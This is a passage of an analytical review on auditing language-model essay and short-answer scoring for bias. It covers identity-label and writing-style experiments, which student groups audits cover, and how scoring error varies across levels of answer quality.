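*Feedback or Filtering?* used the same texts without a rubric and added a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores again rose when the models received identity information, with the largest increase in Gemini (effect size 1.01). The models' explanations also shifted from emphasising emotional insight towards grammar, structure and clarity. This suggests that the identity information affected which criteria the models applied, although a model's explanation may not accurately describe how it produced the score.

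In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) changed only the student's stated race. He asked ChatGPT to score a third-grade pupil's story about astronauts from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and other conventions. The prompt described the writer as a "White" student in one version and a "Black" student in the other. ChatGPT gave the story 1 for the White student and 0 for the Black student. Its feedback mentioned "several" errors in the first case and "numerous" errors in the second. This demonstration was separate from Hardy's main study, a meta-analysis of 890 results on how well language models score short answers.

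Hardy presents this as evidence of racial discrimination, and points out that a teacher may see only one response. But Hardy tested only one essay, with one run per label, on 1 May 2024. If ChatGPT gave this story a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time, whatever the label, it would still produce Hardy's result in one out of four attempts. The example shows what a biased score would look like in a classroom, but it does not establish that race caused the difference.

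Hardy's other experiment had more repeated trials, though it concerned lesson planning instead of scoring. He used Khanmigo, an AI assistant for teachers, to write education plans for an imaginary pupil struggling in maths. Among 69 distinct plans, the assistant recommended small-group or individual teaching in 81 per cent of those for a White pupil and 28 per cent for a Black pupil. This is much stronger evidence that a racial label can affect a language model's output in education.

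### Training an engine on demographic data

All these experiments used general language models. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ch'ng and Chua (2026) instead fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on essays from ASAP 2.0. They trained one engine on the essays and questions alone, and another on the same text with each student's gender, race, economic status, disability status and English-learner status added at the start.

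The demographic data made the engine less accurate, lowering its QWK from 0.727 to 0.656. Ch'ng and Chua also made 19 comparisons of scoring errors between pairs of groups. The difference was not significant in 15 comparisons without the demographic data and in 12 with it. Average scores rose in every group, by between 0.11 and 0.20 of a point. They rose by 0.20 for students with disabilities and 0.13 for other students, and by 0.17 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.11 for others.

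Ch'ng and Chua conclude that the data led the engine to favour historically marginalised groups. However, the larger increases mostly went to groups with lower human scores, and a less accurate engine tends to pull low scores towards the middle. Their design cannot rule out this explanation because it compares two separately trained engines. To find out how the second engine uses a label, an auditor would have to change the label on an essay and have that same engine score it again.

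Ch'ng and Chua also cite an experiment in which Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues swapped personal names within essays and found no apparent effect on the scores of a BERT-based engine. That may be because names are a weak cue. In *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), four language models wrote feedback on 600 PERSUADE essays. When the prompt stated a student's race, language status or disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

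The way an audit conveys a student's identity can change its conclusion. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of conveying identity to seven language models and warns against drawing conclusions from one cue, especially an explicit statement that would rarely occur in real use. If the label "Black" changes an essay's score, this does not show that a typical Black student's essay would be affected in the same way without the label.

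### Changing how the answer is written

An engine that receives only the answer can still respond to how a student writes. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 questions in each of three subjects, mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of every answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal answer to an algebra question began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

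Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the answers from 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge only content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English. Both models still gave essays lower scores when they were rewritten in any of the three ways.

| Change to the essay | Llama: points lost | Llama: d | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
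| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The values of d are so large because Jadhav and colleagues divided the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes, which was only about 0.45 for informal essays scored by Llama. Since all scores were whole numbers, at least 16 of the 20 essays must have lost exactly two points. That penalty was large on a ten-point scale and very consistent, but the d values do not mean that scores fell by four standard deviations relative to the spread of scores among essays.

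In mathematics and programming, 11 of the 12 conditions had no significant effect. In the other, Qwen scored mathematics answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing (d = 0.59, p = 0.017). About one of the experiment's 18 tests would reach significance by chance even if style had no effect, so this result needs replication.

Jadhav and colleagues attribute the contrast between subjects to how subjective the scoring is. The rewriting may also have changed more of what mattered in the essays than in the other answers. An equation stays correct when the text around it is put into slang, but an argument may lose precision or force when its wording changes. The researchers wrote and edited the answers themselves, and no independent raters confirmed that the rewritten essays were as good as the originals.

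It is feasible to check rewritten text before using it in an experiment. For an experiment on dialect, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a language model to translate prompts into African American English. An annotator reviewed all 546 components of the translated prompts for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped content, and the researchers corrected them before testing any model.

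Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found much smaller effects of style in a different kind of test. Students read about a difficult situation, such as two friends disagreeing over a group project, and explained what they would do. The test measures skills such as collaboration and problem-solving, so spelling and sophisticated writing should not affect the score. The scoring engine uses GPT-5 models to identify relevant features of an answer, and a regression trained on human ratings combines them into a score from 1 to 5.

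Walsh and Ivan selected 545 real answers from 318 students, spread across the range of machine scores. They introduced random spelling errors, had a language model rewrite the answers at different reading levels, added unnecessary text, and paired answers with the wrong questions. The table shows selected results, with d based on the standard deviation of the scores.

| Version of the answers | Mean score | d |
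|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | – |
| Errors in 10% of characters | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| Errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Rewritten at reading grade 3.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at reading grade 7.6 | 3.10 | −0.01 |
| Rewritten at reading grade 13.2 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
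| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Spelling errors made little difference to scores until the text was almost illegible. This result is more convincing because the engine did respond to mismatched content, giving low scores to answers to the wrong question. Repeating an answer lowered its score, whereas Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier test of another engine in which repetition added 0.93 of a point on a six-point scale.

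Reading level had a small but fairly steady effect on scores. The originals had an average reading grade of 10.5, and Walsh and Ivan emphasise that differences of up to about six grades made little difference. However, scores for the simplest and most complex versions differed by 0.33 of a point, or about 0.29 of a standard deviation. Some of this may reflect lost content, since the simplest versions were 22 per cent shorter than the originals.

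The spelling errors were random character changes, which made the text harder to read than most real misspellings would. But they did not resemble the regular patterns in the writing of English learners or dialect speakers, so the experiment does not rule out a penalty for those patterns. Both researchers work for the company that administers the test.

### When style belongs to the construct

A penalty for style is unfair only if style is not part of the construct, meaning what the test is intended to measure. The TOEFL email rubric covers tone, so an engine should give a lower score to an email with unsuitable slang. The same penalty would be construct-irrelevant on a science question that asks only for an explanation. Hardy's prompt asked for a score for conventions, so spelling was relevant to that score but race was not.

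The essay penalties found by Jadhav and colleagues are errors because they told the models to ignore style. They would not automatically be errors in a writing test that gives credit for formal language. If an edit affects something the rubric covers, the true score changes too, and the simple paired difference no longer measures bias. The auditor then needs trained raters to score both versions, without any one rater seeing the same essay twice, and can calculate

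excess effect = (change in machine score) − (change in human score).

If non-native phrasing lowers human scores by 0.5 of a point and machine scores by 1.2, the engine takes off 0.7 more than the rubric seems to require. This comparison again relies on human raters as the standard. Walsh and Ivan cite research in which spelling errors strongly affected human scores, so an engine that correctly ignores spelling on a content question could look too lenient by comparison.

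Holistic essay rubrics are the hardest case because they combine argument, organisation and language in one score. Such a rubric may include credit for clear language without specifying how much an unusual preposition should lower the score. An experiment can measure the reduction, but the test-makers have to decide whether it is justified.

### Applying the results to high-stakes tests

The identity experiments have limited relevance to engines that never receive identity data. Ch'ng and Chua found that the datasets used to train essay-scoring engines consist mainly of essays and scores. A testing programme can prevent an engine from responding directly to identity labels by withholding them, although students may still reveal their background in what they write.

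Classroom tools are more exposed to information about students' identities. In Education Week (2026), Phalen, a researcher on *Marked Pedagogies*, warns that tools connected to school systems may have access to students' background characteristics. A teacher might also mention a student's background in a prompt, thinking it is helpful context.

The style experiments are more relevant to high-stakes tests than the identity experiments, because every engine processes the student's wording. But Jadhav and colleagues tested general models guided only by a prompt. An engine fine-tuned on thousands of human scores might penalise informal language less, or more if its raters did. Walsh and Ivan's engine was trained on human ratings, but for a test used mainly for low-stakes purposes.

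Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, average scores changed significantly, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. These were changes in overall severity, and the comparisons do not show whether a penalty for style or identity would change as much. They are still a good reason to repeat an experiment whenever the model changes, and to be cautious about applying results from GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 to current models.

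Even when style has a reliable effect on scores, its contribution to the gap between groups also depends on how often each group writes in that style. Suppose informal language lowers a score by 1.9 points, and 30 per cent of one group's essays are informal compared with 10 per cent of another's. The penalty would add 0.2 × 1.9, or 0.38 of a point, to the gap between their average scores. If both groups wrote informally equally often, the penalty would add nothing to the gap, but every student who wrote that way would still lose 1.9 points.

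That calculation assumes the penalty is the same for weak and strong answers, which neither style experiment establishes. Jadhav and colleagues started only from good answers, which they had scored between 7 and 10. Walsh and Ivan included weak answers but reported each effect as an average over the whole sample. An engine could ignore misspellings in an excellent answer but penalise them heavily in a weak one, which contains less other evidence that the student understood the question.

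## Which groups audits cover, and why most are demographic

Most research on automated scoring does not test fairness. *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* (Li, Kurimchak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 studies published since January 2023. In its preliminary results, 55 per cent of the studies mentioned fairness, but only 11.2 per cent, about 12 studies, tested it.

People who test for fairness usually compare demographic groups, and usually with a single measure. Bulut and colleagues write that in practice people typically calculate, or at least report, only the SMD for each group, so testing programmes may make other checks that they never publish. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) describes a similar habit in educational data mining, which builds predictive models from student records. The most common approach there is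 to compare a model's accuracy between groups.

### The groups researchers have studied

In *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, Baker and Hawn (2022) reviewed studies of many kinds of algorithms, including ones that predict which students will drop out. The table counts the studies they describe for each characteristic, and some studies appear in more than one row.

| Characteristic | All educational algorithms | Scoring of writing or speech |
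|---|---|---|
| Gender | 11 | 2 |
| Race or ethnicity | 10 | 3 |
| Nationality | 5 | 3 |
| Parents' education | 3 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0 |
| Native language | 2 | 2 |
| Disability | 2 | 1 |
| Urban or rural location | 2 | 0 |
| International student status | 1 | 0 |
| Military family | 1 | 0 |
| Dialect | 0 | 0 |

Baker and Hawn found no study of non-binary or transgender students and only one that included indigenous students as a group. Nearly all the studies had authors working in the United States. In a 2023 chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee still described the international evidence as focused on gender and race.

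Baker and Hawn distinguish known biases, whose size and causes researchers roughly understand, from unknown ones. An unknown bias may affect a group that nobody has examined, or a familiar group in ways that nobody can yet predict. For example, one study found that ETS's e-rater gave Hispanic and Asian American 11th graders higher scores than human raters did. Later studies of a newer version on the GRE did not find this, but they found that e-rater gave African American test-takers substantially lower scores than human raters did on some types of essay. Audit results for one engine therefore don't reliably predict results for another, even for the most studied groups.

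### Why the focus is demographic

Anti-discrimination law gives auditors a ready-made list of groups. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) lists the characteristics that US law protects, including race, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability. British law has a similar list. But the law can also discourage openness. Baker and Hawn warn that a company that publishes evidence of bias in its own product risks a lawsuit.

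Test-makers were also comparing demographic groups long before they had scoring engines. Madaio and colleagues trace statistical comparisons of test questions by race and gender back to at least 1961. Some older tests assumed that students knew about polo, regattas and horse riding. In 1968, the researcher Anne Cleary studied whether admissions tests were fair to Black and white applicants at recently integrated universities. Specialists at first compared groups' average scores, then came to prefer differential item functioning. When scoring engines arrived, auditors already had statistical methods and demographic categories they could use.

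Which groups audits cover depends at least as much on the information in test records as on the law. Religion has legal protection in both countries, yet Baker and Hawn found no studies of religious minorities. Family income is not on the American list, but several audits of the PERSUADE essays cover economic status because the collection includes it. Baker and Hawn think convenience explains part of the pattern, since American institutions often collect the categories used in the census. To demonstrate their auditing software on an earlier public collection of essays, Madnani and colleagues had to invent a native language for each writer because the collection contained no demographic data.

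Auditors also have real harms in mind. In 2020, when the pandemic led the UK to cancel school exams, the exam regulator used a formula to assign grades. Baker and Hawn report that it gave lower grades to students in state schools and better grades to students in small independent schools, sometimes better than their teachers had predicted. After large protests, the government abandoned the formula. The formula was not a scoring engine, because there were no exam answers to score. School type is also not a protected characteristic, so an audit limited to protected characteristics could have missed the main problem.

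### Groups that theory allows

Test fairness theory has never required groups to be demographic. Xi (2010), in *How Do We Go About Investigating Test Fairness?*, refers to "identifiable and relevant" subgroups and gives field of study as one example. If an English test includes a passage about cell biology, biologists may do better on it than equally good English speakers who studied history.

Madnani and colleagues also consider the equipment people use to take a test. They cite research showing that screen resolution affected scores on some tests, which would make people with low-resolution screens a relevant group. Their program, RSMTool, lets an auditor define groups by testing conditions or question version, as well as by demographics.

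Writing style can matter in the same way. An engine that relies mainly on length will give low scores to students who write good but concise answers, whatever their background. RSMTool checks for this by calculating how strongly each feature of an answer correlates with human scores once the effect of length is removed. Suppose a vocabulary measure correlates at 0.6 with human scores and 0.7 with length, and length correlates at 0.7 with human scores. The partial correlation is

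(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.22.

Most of the vocabulary measure's apparent value came from its connection with length. An engine that relied heavily on it could disadvantage concise writers, even if its developers had never included a word count.

Another approach, individual fairness, requires that similar people be treated similarly, whatever group they belong to. Similar essays should therefore get similar scores. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) cites a method for testing this in essay scoring, but notes that most research on fairness in education concerns groups. Testing it also requires someone to decide what makes two essays similar, which can raise the same disputes as a scoring rubric.

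### Disability and dialect

Disability is a protected characteristic, but it has received much less attention than race or gender. *AccessEval* (2025) describes the same imbalance in research on language models generally. In *Scoring*, a chapter in a book on fairness in testing, Laitusis still treats automated scoring as a new frontier for people with disabilities.

The limited evidence gives reason for concern. Baker and Hawn describe a study of SpeechRater, ETS's engine for scoring spoken English. The engine was much less accurate for people who seemed to have a speech impairment but had not requested special arrangements than for other test-takers, including those who had requested arrangements for an impairment. The researchers identified the first group from test administrators' notes. An audit that relied on official requests would have counted these people as having no impairment.

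In the US Department of Education's 2021 reading contest, the entries' average standardized mean difference (SMD) for students with special education plans was above 0.10 on two of the eight questions that Bulut and colleagues list. On one of these it was 0.18, and one entry reached 0.28. For English learners, the average was above 0.10 on four questions.

Coverage of disability has improved since Baker and Hawn's review because the PERSUADE corpus records it, but only as a yes or no. That label groups together students whose disabilities may affect their writing in very different ways. An engine could score dyslexic students too low because of their spelling and score all other students with disabilities accurately, and the average for the whole group might still look acceptable.

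Dialect is harder to audit because test records seldom include it. Baker and Hawn suspect that dialect explains some of the differences between racial groups in essay scoring, but they found no study that tested this. *Machines Imitating Humans*, by Nesbitt and Quesen, describes a study of a large school test in which Nesbitt and colleagues used software to detect features of African American English in students' answers and combined them into an index. With the index, an auditor can examine how dialect relates to scores directly, instead of using race as a rough substitute. A more recent paper by Ocumpaugh, Worden and colleagues addresses nonstandard English and the automated scoring of open-ended maths problems.

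### Small groups and combinations of traits

Even when the records identify a group, it may be too small to audit. The one study of indigenous students in Baker and Hawn's review included 44 among its more than 14,000 students, and its results for that group were very unstable.

A rough calculation shows what a group of that size means for an SMD. If machine and human scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r, the 95 per cent margin of error for a group of n students is about

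1.96 × √(2 − 2r) / √n.

With r = 0.8 and n = 44, the margin is 0.19. An unbiased engine would exceed the usual limit of 0.10 about three times in ten, and an engine with a bias of 0.10 could easily appear to have none. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 615 students. Baker and Hawn suggest combining data from several institutions, and Nesbitt and Quesen recommend collecting extra answers from small groups.

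The problem gets worse when auditors consider combinations of traits. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term intersectionality for the way that discrimination against Black women, for example, can differ from discrimination against Black people or women in general. An audit that checks one trait at a time can miss such differences completely. Suppose an engine scores Black girls and white boys 0.2 of a point too low, and Black boys and white girls 0.2 too high. If the four groups are the same size, the average error is zero for girls, boys, Black students and white students.

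Checking every combination of characteristics is impractical. Two genders, seven racial and ethnic groups, and yes-or-no labels for disability, low income and English-learner status produce 112 combinations. A sample of 10,000 students would average 89 per combination, and many combinations would have far fewer. If an auditor tested each one at the 5 per cent level, five or six would probably look biased by chance. It is therefore more sensible to choose in advance a few combinations where there is reason to expect a problem.

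Some group labels are too broad. Baker and Hawn question why researchers group Japanese Americans with Cambodian Americans, and why they treat all learners from China as one group. An auditor with data on tens of thousands of students could often divide such groups further, but only if someone had recorded the finer categories.

### Is equal treatment of groups enough?

Madaio and colleagues object that an algorithm can perform equally well for every group and still reproduce an unjust education system. If a rubric treats African American English as incorrect, for instance, a scoring engine could apply it as accurately to Black students as to white students and pass the audit. They argue that researchers should also question what a test rewards, who decided that, and whether some systems should exist. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social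 Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that audits should measure the social conditions that shape people's outcomes, and warns that corrections based only on traits such as race can create new injustices.

This criticism is strongest for rubrics and the uses of test scores. It is less helpful for choosing between two engines that apply the same rubric, where comparing groups is still useful. Madaio and colleagues themselves accept that identifying group differences may be a good start.

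*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* notes that much of the research on fairness in educational AI focuses on demographic groups, and proposes sorting answers by quality as well. Demographic comparisons can miss errors that the engine makes at one level of quality. Suppose 40 per cent of students in every group write a middling answer, and the engine scores a quarter of these answers one point too high, another quarter one point too low, and all other answers correctly. Every group then has an SMD of zero, even though one student in five gets the wrong score.

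Defenders of demographic audits can argue that the law protects people from discrimination based on race, sex or disability, but not based on whether they write middling answers. Madnani and colleagues, drawing on Xi, say that unfair scores can deny people from disadvantaged groups careers and resources that they deserve. Baker and Hawn would look for algorithmic bias only in relation to characteristics that a teacher or the designer of a learning system cannot change, such as race or native language. This would exclude answer quality, because teaching can improve a student's answers.

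These are good reasons to keep demographic audits, but not to audit only demographic groups. Baker and Hawn's test is meant to exclude cases such as students who deliberately trick a learning system, which a student with a half-right answer hasn't done. Baker and Hawn also warn against looking for bias only "under the lamppost" of legally protected groups.

The engine in the example would pass even an audit of separation, which compares answers of equal quality, because its errors on middling answers are equally common in every group. Few audits test separation anyway, if most rely on the SMD.

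Some guidance does include quality, but as a secondary check. Nesbitt and Quesen recommend examining agreement at each score point for a group when its summary statistics raise a concern, so the engine in the example might never get this check. In *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed 46 studies from 2022 to 2025 and found that scoring was sensitive to learners' proficiency. They discuss this under robustness, and list writing style and first language as the recurring concerns under fairness.

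Sorting answers by quality avoids many of the obstacles to auditing other groups. It requires no information about a student's race, disability or dialect, so it creates no new privacy risk. Any audit that compares machine scores with human scores already has the data to try it, although errors in the human scores will put some answers at the wrong quality level.

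## Measuring scoring error at each level of response quality

An auditor who sorts answers by quality needs human scores that are reliable enough to sort by. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, which Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues published in May 2026, uses answers that two specialists in biology education scored with very little disagreement. It tests for quality-conditioned fairness, the requirement that an engine be equally accurate at every level of response quality. If

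error(t) = average of |M − T| among answers with true score t,

then error(t) should be the same for every t. In practice, an expert's score has to stand in for T.

The engines' scores were close to the expert's for very good and very bad answers, but the engines made many more errors on the answers in between. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues call this mid-range degradation.

### Two questions, ten categories and five scorers

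One question asked high-school students to explain how carbon monoxide from cigarettes makes exercise harder, and the other asked how a shortage of red blood cells has the same effect. Both were in Hebrew and resembled questions common in Israel's school-leaving exam in biology. They shared a rubric of ten yes-or-no categories, each for something a full explanation should contain, such as a change in the rate or amount of energy production. An answer's quality level is the number of categories, from 0 to 10, that the first expert found in it.

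The researchers collected training answers from 669 students at 25 schools, and test answers from 152 other students two years later. The first expert, who had also written the questions and the rubric, scored all the test answers, and the researchers treated those scores as correct. They then compared five other scorers with the first expert:

- A second expert scored the test answers after a short refresher on the rubric.
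- The fine-tuned model was DictaBERT, a Hebrew relative of BERT. The researchers trained a separate version for each category of each question, using all 669 students' answers.
- GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did few-shot scoring. Each received a separate prompt for every category, with ten scored examples, five that contained the category and five that did not. The researchers ran each prompt three times and took the majority verdict.

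The error for an answer is the number of categories on which a scorer differs from the first expert. Suppose the first expert finds categories 1 to 6 in an answer, and an engine finds categories 1 to 4 and 7. The engine missed two categories and added one, so its error is 3, although its total of 5 is only one below the expert's 6.

### Accurate at both ends, wrong in the middle

The table shows the average error at every second level of quality. The bottom row averages all eleven levels.

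| Categories in the answer | Second expert, question 1 | Fine-tuned model, question 1 | Claude, question 1 | GPT-5.2, question 1 | GPT-5.2, question 2 | Claude, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 5.14 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 4.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.96 | 2.61 | 4.06 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 2.70 |
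| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 2.18 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.66 | 1.42 | 3.86 |

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on complete answers, but got about three categories in ten wrong when an answer contained six of them. The second expert differed from the first by an average of at most 0.67 of a category at every level of both questions.

The fine-tuned model also did worse on mid-quality answers, but its average error never exceeded 1.5 categories. On complete answers to question 2, however, its average error was 1.18 while both GPT models made no errors, so an auditor who tested only excellent answers would choose the wrong engine.

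GPT-4o needed some examples to score middling answers reasonably well. On question 1, its average error at level 5 was 3.5 categories with two examples and 2.4 with ten. Most of the overall improvement on that question came between two and four examples, and further examples helped little. Two examples were enough for it to score complete answers almost perfectly.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues conclude that how much scoring degrades on mid-range responses depends strongly on how much an engine has been adapted to the task. The comparison within GPT-4o supports this, because only the number of examples changed. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is weaker evidence, since that model also differs in design and size. Claude's performance fits this conclusion less well, because it came close to the fine-tuned model on question 1 with only ten examples per category.

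On question 2, however, Claude was by far the worst scorer. An answer at level 0 contains none of the categories, so any error there is undeserved credit. Claude credited these answers with an average of 5.57 of the ten categories, slightly more than the five expected from coin tosses. It also missed an average of 2.18 categories in complete answers. The two questions share a rubric and call for similar explanations, so a lack of biological knowledge probably wasn't the cause. The prompts or examples for question 2 may have misled Claude, but the researchers offer no explanation.

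### Errors that depend on the rest of the answer

Engines might do worse in the middle simply because some categories are hard to detect and others are easy to credit by mistake. The published averages are enough to test this. Suppose an engine has two fixed error rates for each category, a miss rate when the category is present and a false-credit rate when it is absent. The expected error for any answer is then

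sum of the miss rates for the categories present + sum of the false-credit rates for the categories absent.

At level 0, every category is absent, so the average error is the sum of all ten false-credit rates, which is 1.10 for GPT-5.2 on question 1. At level 10, every category is present, so the average error is the sum of all ten miss rates, which is 0.09 for the same model and question. In any other answer, each category contributes only one of its two rates, so the expected error cannot exceed 1.10 + 0.09 = 1.19.

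GPT-5.2's error exceeded that limit at every level from 2 to 8, even though the limit is generous. If all the categories had the same two error rates, the expected error at level 6 would be 0.4 × 1.10 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.49, but the observed error was 2.96. The engine must therefore judge the same category less accurately in a middling answer than in a very good or very bad one.

This is partly true of the other scorers as well. On question 1, the limit is 0.36 for the fine-tuned model, whose error reached 1.44, and 0.09 for the second expert, whose error reached 0.67. Middling answers seem to be harder to score for all the scorers, but the effect on the second expert was much smaller.

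A likely reason is that students with partial understanding express some categories vaguely. A student who writes that smokers "get less energy" may or may not mean that their cells produce less of it. Another possibility is that an engine's overall rating of an answer affects how it scores each category. An engine that marked every category as present in answers it rated highly, and as absent in all others, would make no errors at levels 0 and 10 but would get four or six categories wrong in each answer at level 6. The prompts included an instruction to consider one category at a time, but that may not have prevented this effect.

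Vague wording should cause errors in both directions, while a good general impression should cause undeserved credit. The researchers did not analyse the direction of the errors, so readers cannot use the published results to distinguish between the two explanations.

Mistakes by the first expert are a poor explanation because they would also have increased the second expert's apparent error, which stayed below 0.7.

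### Equal treatment of groups and equal accuracy across levels

Separation compares equally good answers from different groups. An engine can satisfy it without being equally accurate at every level of quality, and the reverse is also possible. The table shows four invented engines, each scoring answers whose true scores are 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Engine | Machine scores in group A | Machine scores in group B | Separation | Quality-conditioned fairness |
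|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | Holds | Holds |
| Lenient on middling answers | 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 | Holds | Fails |
| Lenient to A and harsh to B | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | Fails | Holds |
| Harsh on B's middling answers | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 4 | Fails | Fails |

An engine that is lenient on middling answers passes a test of separation, but it will still raise the average score of whichever group writes more of those answers. Loukina and colleagues' simulated engine lowered the average score of German speakers in a similar way.

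The engine that scores every answer one point too high for group A and one point too low for group B is equally accurate at every level of response quality, yet it is clearly unfair. Quality-conditioned fairness can therefore supplement a comparison of groups but cannot replace it.

The requirement also sets no standard for accuracy. GPT-5.2 would have met it if it had made three errors on every answer, including the best ones. An auditor can avoid rewarding such an engine by setting a maximum error for every level, or by subtracting the second expert's error from the engine's. On question 1, GPT-5.2's error minus the second expert's was 1.10 categories at level 0, 2.53 at level 6 and zero at level 10.

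### Earlier signs, and leniency towards weak answers

Several earlier studies had reported that language models score very good and very poor answers more accurately than those in between. In *Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) had GPT-4 grade 25 solutions to an electrical circuit problem an average of 15 times each. GPT-4 gave one correct solution full marks on all four criteria every time, and gave a very poor one close to zero. But a solution that reached a wrong answer by a roundabout route averaged about 2 out of 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 between runs. GPT-4's partial-credit marks also differed from the human grader's.

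GPT-4's total scores were also almost 0.9 points higher than Kortemeyer's, on average. This was a small exploratory study in which versions of GPT wrote all the solutions and Kortemeyer was the only human grader.

*LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education* (Grévisse, 2024) used a much larger sample of 2,288 exam answers from the University of Luxembourg. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro seemed to agree with teachers most on completely right and completely wrong answers. When GPT-4 gave full marks, the teacher had done the same 91 per cent of the time.

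Part of this pattern may come from the way Grévisse displayed the results. A Bland–Altman plot normally shows the difference between two scores against their average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average can be 0 only if both scores are 0, and 1 only if both are 1, so the scores always agree perfectly at the two ends of the plot. An auditor should sort answers by the human score alone, as the biology study did.

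A scoring engine can be stricter than teachers on average and still be lenient towards weak answers. In the Luxembourg results, GPT-4 was slightly stricter than the teachers overall, with an average grade of 0.65 against their 0.68. Yet answers that a teacher had given zero received a median of a third of the marks from both models.

Noise in the teachers' grades could account for some of the leniency. Only one person graded each answer, and some of the zeros probably reflect unusually severe grading. Suppose a single grade has a reliability of 0.7 and true scores are linearly related to grades. With a mean grade of 0.68, even a perfect engine would give answers graded 0 an average score of 0.68 × (1 − 0.7), or about 0.20. This estimate is probably too high for plainly wrong answers, which teachers seldom misjudge. A second set of grades would show how much of the leniency is real.

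Chang and Ginter (2024), in *Automatic Short Answer Grading for Finnish with ChatGPT*, found leniency on a larger scale. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2,000 answers from ten undergraduate courses. Teachers had failed 59 of the 200 answers that they graded pass/fail. Without examples, GPT-3.5 failed 18, so it passed at least 41 that the teachers had failed. With one example of each grade, it failed 53. Much of the leniency therefore seems to have come from the model having no information about the teachers' standard, especially as Chang and Ginter had no grading criteria to include in the prompt.

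This kind of leniency makes accuracy uneven even if the engine interprets every answer equally well. On 13 questions, GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, gave every answer full marks, so its scores were perfectly accurate for the best students and completely wrong for the worst.

Leniency persists in newer models. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did. But a higher average does not show which students gained.

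### When the errors fall at the ends instead

Some engines score less accurately at the ends of the scale than in the middle. The open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested on school essays gave scores near the middle of the scale, so their errors were large for the weakest and strongest essays.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, found something similar in 17 small open-weight models. The models sorted answers to science questions into five categories, including correct, contradictory, irrelevant, and partly correct but incomplete. To estimate how hard each answer was to grade, the researchers used

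P(model is right) = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the answer + adjustment for the question),

where σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They then divided the answers into five equal groups by difficulty.

Accuracy fell sharply in the hardest group. In one of the two collections of answers, Gemma-3-12B labelled about 16.6 per cent of this group correctly and Llama-3.1-8B about 2.1 per cent. This decline is unsurprising because the researchers had calculated difficulty from the same models' mistakes. More informatively, as difficulty rose, the models increasingly labelled correct, contradictory and irrelevant answers as partly correct. They also often labelled the hard partly correct answers as correct.

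The form of the score probably helps to explain these differences. An engine that has to give one number, or one label from a range, can default to a middle value when it is uncertain, which makes its errors largest at the ends. In the biology study, the engines had to mark each category yes or no. They had no middle value to give, so uncertainty about vague answers led directly to wrong verdicts. If this is right, auditors cannot assume that errors are always largest in the middle, and have to measure error across the whole scale.

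### Wrong answers differ more than right ones

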